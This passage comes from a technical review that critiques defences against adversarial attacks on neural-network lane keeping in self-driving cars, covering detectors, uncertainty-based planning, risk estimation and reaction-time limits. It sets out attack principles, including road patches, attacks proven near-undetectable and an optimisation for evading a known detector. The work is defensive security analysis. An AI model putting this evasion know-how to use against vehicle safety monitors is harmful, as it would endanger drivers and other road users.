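They tested the method in CARLA on 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. The car had to follow another vehicle and stay in its lane using LaneNet and a YOLO object detector. With perfect perception, it was safe in all 54 scenarios. With the real detectors, it was safe only in the nine with clear weather, and it left its lane or hit the other vehicle in all 45 with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe (73%).

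In the other 12, the true state was outside the inferred set at some point. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but the safety proof requires it to do so every time. Whether a wrong set led to failure evidently also depended on the controller. Nine of the 12 failures involved a version of pure pursuit, which steers towards a point further along the path, and three involved the Stanley controller. The third controller, a simple geometric one, had none on the same roads in the same weather.

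The corrected car took an average of 2.8% longer to finish than a car with perfect perception. In the nine clear-weather scenarios, where the original system was already safe, the delay still averaged 2.6%, based on the published figures.

The proof also assumes that an action that is safe in the riskiest state is safe in the less risky ones. This is reasonable for braking but can fail for steering. For example, if the car could be anywhere from 0.70 m left of centre to 0.72 m right, the riskiest state is on the right, so the controller steers left. That is the wrong direction if the car is actually near the left-hand line. Miao and colleagues tested bad weather but not attacks, and an attack could easily produce outputs that were never paired with the true state in the training data.

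### Checking the detected lines

In *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021) leave the lane detector unchanged and check its results with a second, much smaller network. For each detected line, software cuts out a strip of the image along the curve and straightens it into a 128-by-40-pixel picture. The small network classifies the strip as showing a real lane line or not. The researchers trained it on real lines and on invented curves that start on a real line and drift away from it.

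The check adds about 10% to the processing time. On recorded TuSimple images, it caught 96% of the false lines that LaneNet detected when an attacker changed every colour value by up to 8 brightness steps. It also wrongly rejected 4% of true lines. With two lines per frame and 20 frames a second, it would wrongly reject a line more than once a second, so a car couldn't react to each rejection. Waiting for three rejections in a row would cut false alarms to about one every six and a half minutes if the wrong rejections were independent, but they probably aren't, because a worn line stays worn from one frame to the next.

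The verifier caught at least 98% of false lines in tests with patches, but the design of the tests weakens this result. The patches barely redrew the lanes as the attacker intended, and Xu and colleagues took each strip along the line the attacker wanted rather than the one LaneNet detected. Much of such a strip may have been bare asphalt, which is easy to reject. A tar seam, or a dirty road patch that bends the detected line by half a metre, is harder to reject.

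### Planning around uncertain lines

OpenPilot steers by averaging the detected lane lines with a path that its network predicts directly, weighting each by the network's confidence in it. On a dirty road patch, confidence in the lines drops and the predicted path gains weight, but the patch bends that path too.

Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, treat the drop in confidence as a warning. They estimate the uncertainty of each point on a line as

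σ²_total = σ²_model + σ²_data.

The network predicts the data term. The model term comes from running the network 20 times, each time with a random fifth of its units switched off, and measuring how much the outputs vary. When confidence falls below a threshold, the planner moves each line inwards by one standard deviation and relies more on the less uncertain line. The car also brakes hard and reuses the most confident output from the last seven frames.

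In closed-loop simulation at 20 m/s, attacks moved the original OpenPilot 0.8 to 1.2 m sideways and the modified version 0.1 to 0.4 m. The smaller shift keeps the car inside a highway lane, but 0.4 m would exceed the 0.285 m available on a local road. The stored frames help only briefly, because seven frames cover 0.35 seconds and a longer attack fills the store with bad outputs. Jiao and colleagues found that confidence stayed fairly stable in ordinary driving, but they don't report how often false triggers occur, which matters when every trigger brakes the car hard.

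### Forecasting a departure

Sharifi and colleagues forecast whether the vehicle is about to break its safety limit, rather than judging whether perception is wrong. Their forecaster uses the recent outputs of the learned component, the recent true distances from the centreline and facts such as the weather. It predicts a range of values for the safety measure over the next three seconds, which they treat as the minimum time a driver needs to take over at 30 mph. Using the upper end of the range gives more cautious warnings.

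For lane keeping, they used 175 short simulated drives with the DAVE-2 steering network. The best of four forecasting models gave these results:

| Forecast value used | Violations predicted | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 62.7% | 88.0% |
| 95th percentile | 91.8% | 71.4% |
| 99.5th percentile | 98.5% | 60.5% |

At the most cautious setting, the forecaster missed very few violations, but two warnings in five were false. It did much better with the taxiing aircraft, predicting virtually every violation of the 5 m limit, and 92.4% of its warnings were correct. The forecaster had far more training data for the aircraft, which probably helped. But in many runs the aircraft settled on an imaginary line more than 5 m from the real one, and the score appears to include periods when the aircraft was already over the limit, which are easy to predict. The test data also came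 from later parts of the same runs as the training data, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the forecaster would work in unfamiliar weather.

The forecaster needs the true distance from the lane centre, which is hard to measure in a car. Sharifi and colleagues suggest satellite positioning, but an ordinary receiver can be wrong by several metres, far more than the 0.735 m of free space in a highway lane. A car with an independent position accurate to a few centimetres could instead compare that position directly with the camera's estimate.

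### Reacting only to errors that matter

Most perception errors are harmless, and a car that stopped for each one would be unusable. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a method, developed at NVIDIA, that raises an alarm only when an error makes the planned motion dangerous. It starts from a separate monitor that has already found a fault, such as a vehicle that the radar detected and the camera missed. Software then builds an alternative scene that includes the vehicle, and predicts how traffic might move in both scenes. The risk is

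R = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ),

where A is the danger of the planned path in the perceived scene, B is its danger in the alternative scene, and θ is a limit that A rarely exceeds. A high value means that a plan that looks safe is probably dangerous if the alternative scene is the real one. A missed car in a distant lane hardly changes the danger, so it causes no alarm.

They tested this on 100 simulated scenarios, 24 of which ended in a collision. With the best setting, the method raised an alarm in 22 of those 24 and in 5 of the other 76. An alternative method, which assumes the worst behaviour from every vehicle, detected one more collision, but about three-quarters of its alarms were false. The new method's first alarm came a median of 3.03 seconds before the collision.

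The method's statistical guarantee doesn't seem to cover that best setting, where θ is the value that 99% of the perceived scene's danger scores fall below. With 1,000 samples, the formula adds a margin of 3.9 percentage points for sampling error, so θ would have to be above 102.9% of the scores, which is impossible. The measured results may still be sound.

A bigger limitation is that Antonante and colleagues assumed a working monitor and created the alternative scenes by adding small errors to the simulator's true scene. They therefore tested how well the method estimates an error's importance when the car already has a roughly correct alternative scene. For lane position, the camera is often the only source, so the car may have no other data to build an alternative from. Only 5 of the 100 scenarios involved an error in the car's estimate of its own position.

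### Recognising an attack in the images

Sahu and colleagues trained the AD² detector to compare overlapping views from three cameras, and each view with the one before it. The detector classifies the images as normal or as showing one of the three attacks the team had used on driving agents: blur, ghost objects and coloured stripes.

On 4,450 test samples from a different route, the detector caught all 2,670 attacked samples and raised no false alarms on the 1,780 clean ones, taking 0.16 milliseconds per sample. By the 3/N rule, zero false alarms in 1,780 samples are consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 0.17%. At 20 samples a second, that could still mean a false alarm every 30 seconds. Testing on longer drives without attacks would be an easy way to find out.

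AD² was trained on examples of all three attacks. Two general anomaly detectors, designed to detect any departure from normal images, caught all the blur and none of the ghost objects. They also mislabeled almost every clean image as an attack. This suggests that unfamiliar attacks would be much harder to catch, unless they distort the image as obviously as blur does.

A road patch may be especially hard for this kind of detector to catch. Because the patch is a real object on the road, every camera that can see it records it in the right place, and it moves naturally from frame to frame. Blur and electrical interference, by contrast, disturb the image between the scene and the software, so they can make the images from different cameras or successive frames inconsistent.

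### How much time a detector has

An alarm is useful only if it comes while the car can still recover. In Sato and colleagues' main experiment, the patch took cars past the lane-departure limit in about 0.9 seconds. Detection has to happen sooner than that, because the wheels take time to turn back and the car keeps its new heading until it is steered back.

Suppose an attack turns the steering at OpenPilot's maximum rate on a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase at 20 m/s. After a delay of T seconds, a defence notices and returns the wheels to straight at the same rate. The bicycle model gives these results for a highway lane, assuming that the steering wheel turns 14 times as far as the front wheels:

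| Delay T | Sideways speed once the wheels are straight | Time left before the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one frame) | 0.01 m/s | about a minute |
| 0.1 s | 0.05 m/s | 16 s |
| 0.2 s | 0.18 m/s | 3.8 s |
| 0.3 s | 0.42 m/s | 1.5 s |
| 0.5 s | 1.2 m/s | 0.1 s |

The car's sideways speed grows with the square of the delay before a defence reacts. If the defence reacts within two frames, an attentive driver has plenty of time to take over. After 0.3 seconds, straightening the wheels is no longer enough, and the car needs a trustworthy lane estimate to steer back.

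AD² and the lane verifier are fast enough, even if the verifier waits for three rejections. The task-aware method took 0.29 seconds on average on a desktop computer, not counting the fault monitor's time, so it would leave the driver 1.5 seconds at best. Sharifi and colleagues' forecaster calculates its answer in about 2 milliseconds, but its data has only one reading per second, and a patch could take the car out of its lane between two readings. These last two methods are better suited to slower failures, such as a gradual drift or a missed vehicle far ahead.

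### Containing an error without detecting it

A steering limit works even if the error goes undetected. If a car starts out straight and its sideways acceleration never exceeds a, it moves sideways at most ½at² in t seconds. Keeping it within 0.735 m for 2.5 seconds requires a limit of about 0.24 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car could then follow only bends with a radius of 1,700 m or more. A fixed limit strict enough to protect a driver who is slow to react would therefore make lane keeping useless on many roads. A limit that allowed for the bend ahead could be stricter, but the car would have to get the bend's shape from a source other than the attacked camera, such as a map.

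Combining sensors helps only if another sensor measures the same quantity. Even then, if software averages a camera estimate that is wrong by 1.5 m with an exact estimate from another sensor, the result is still wrong by 0.75 m, slightly more than the highway threshold. Comparing the two estimates would show that they disagree but not which one is correct. Antonante and colleagues describe how a system may rely on its camera and discard a correct radar detection as false. Sahu and colleagues' two driving agents left their lanes under continuous blur even though their lidar was working. The researchers credit Interfuser's smaller losses overall to a safety controller that restricts its actions. The controller also explains why Interfuser drives slowly when it is not under attack.

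The driver is the last safeguard and the only one that doesn't depend on the car's sensors, but drivers would learn to ignore real alarms if false ones were frequent.

### Attacks that no detector can reliably catch

Better detectors will not solve the problem completely. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2024) prove in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* that, under certain conditions, an attacker can force a system into an unsafe state while remaining almost undetectable to any possible detector.

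The reasoning is easiest to follow for a linear system. Let the car's state change as

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t),

where u is the steering and A and B are fixed matrices. The attacker replaces the camera images with ones that show a false state z = x − s, and lets the gap s grow according to s(t+1) = A s(t). Subtracting one equation from the other gives

z(t+1) = A z(t) + B u(t).

The false state follows the same equation as a real one, so the images show a car that responds normally to its steering and stays near the centre of its lane while the real car moves away. The only sign a detector could find is the small jump when the gap between the false and real states first appears.

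A standard result in statistics limits what any detector can do:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV.

The total variation distance (TV) measures how different the data look with and without the attack, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). If TV is 0.01, a detector that raises false alarms 1% of the time can catch the attack at most 2% of the time.

The attack is difficult because the attacker must know how the vehicle moves and be able to replace the images completely, not just alter them within a set limit. If other sensors also reveal the car's motion, the attacker may have to falsify those too. For nonlinear systems, the attack can come arbitrarily close to undetectable only if the attacker's running estimate of the true state is accurate enough. Without such an estimate, how well the attack stays hidden depends on how well the controller normally performs and how far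 the attacker wants to push the vehicle. A controller that returns the vehicle to its course faster makes the attack easier to hide.

The vehicle must also be unstable when left alone, so that a tiny gap grows by itself. A car on a straight road is only mildly unstable, because with the wheels straight, a heading error stays constant and the car drifts sideways at a steady speed. At 20 m/s, a hidden heading error of 0.1° would take about 21 seconds to carry the car out of a highway lane, and an error of 1° would take about 2.1 seconds. The attacker can therefore choose a small initial jump that is hard to detect or a quick departure, but not both. A slow drift also gives an attentive driver, who sees the real road, time to notice.

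A printed road patch is far from meeting these conditions because it can't respond to the car or control the whole image. Khazraei and colleagues note that an existing detector easily catches an earlier attack that used black lines painted on the road. Detectors can still be useful against simpler attacks, even though the theorem rules out a perfect detector.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

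A detector that catches every published attack may fail as soon as someone designs an attack to avoid it. If D(x) is the detector's suspicion score for an image and τ is the score that triggers an alarm, an informed attacker solves

maximise |f(x + δ) − f(x)| subject to D(x + δ) < τ,

in addition to any perturbation budget. When the detector is a neural network, its gradient shows the attacker how to lower the suspicion score. Keeping the detector secret gives little lasting protection if it ships in every car, since attackers can buy one and study it.

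When Xu and colleagues tested their lane verifier, the share of false lines it missed rose from 3.9% to 9.8% if the attacker knew about the verifier and changed the whole image. The straightening step blocked the attacker's gradient calculation, so the researchers attacked the lane detector first and the verifier second. An attacker who found a way to optimise against both at once could probably get more false lines past the verifier.

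The other defences have had easier tests. Jiao and colleagues used the original dirty road patch, which wasn't optimised to keep OpenPilot's confidence high. The same network produces the confidence score and the lane lines, so an attacker could optimise the patch for both. If confidence never fell, the defence would never start. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers knew nothing about AD². They argue that adapting to it would take very precise sound or electromagnetic signals. That is plausible for blur and stripes, but it doesn't apply to the ghost objects, which the attacker adds digitally.

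A fair test of a detector would measure how far an informed attacker can move the car before an alarm, and the false-alarm rate in ordinary driving. A detector that attackers can evade may still be useful if evading it forces them to use a weaker or slower attack. For example, a defence that limits every undetected attack to 0.2 m of lateral deviation would keep a centred car in its lane even if it never identified an attack.
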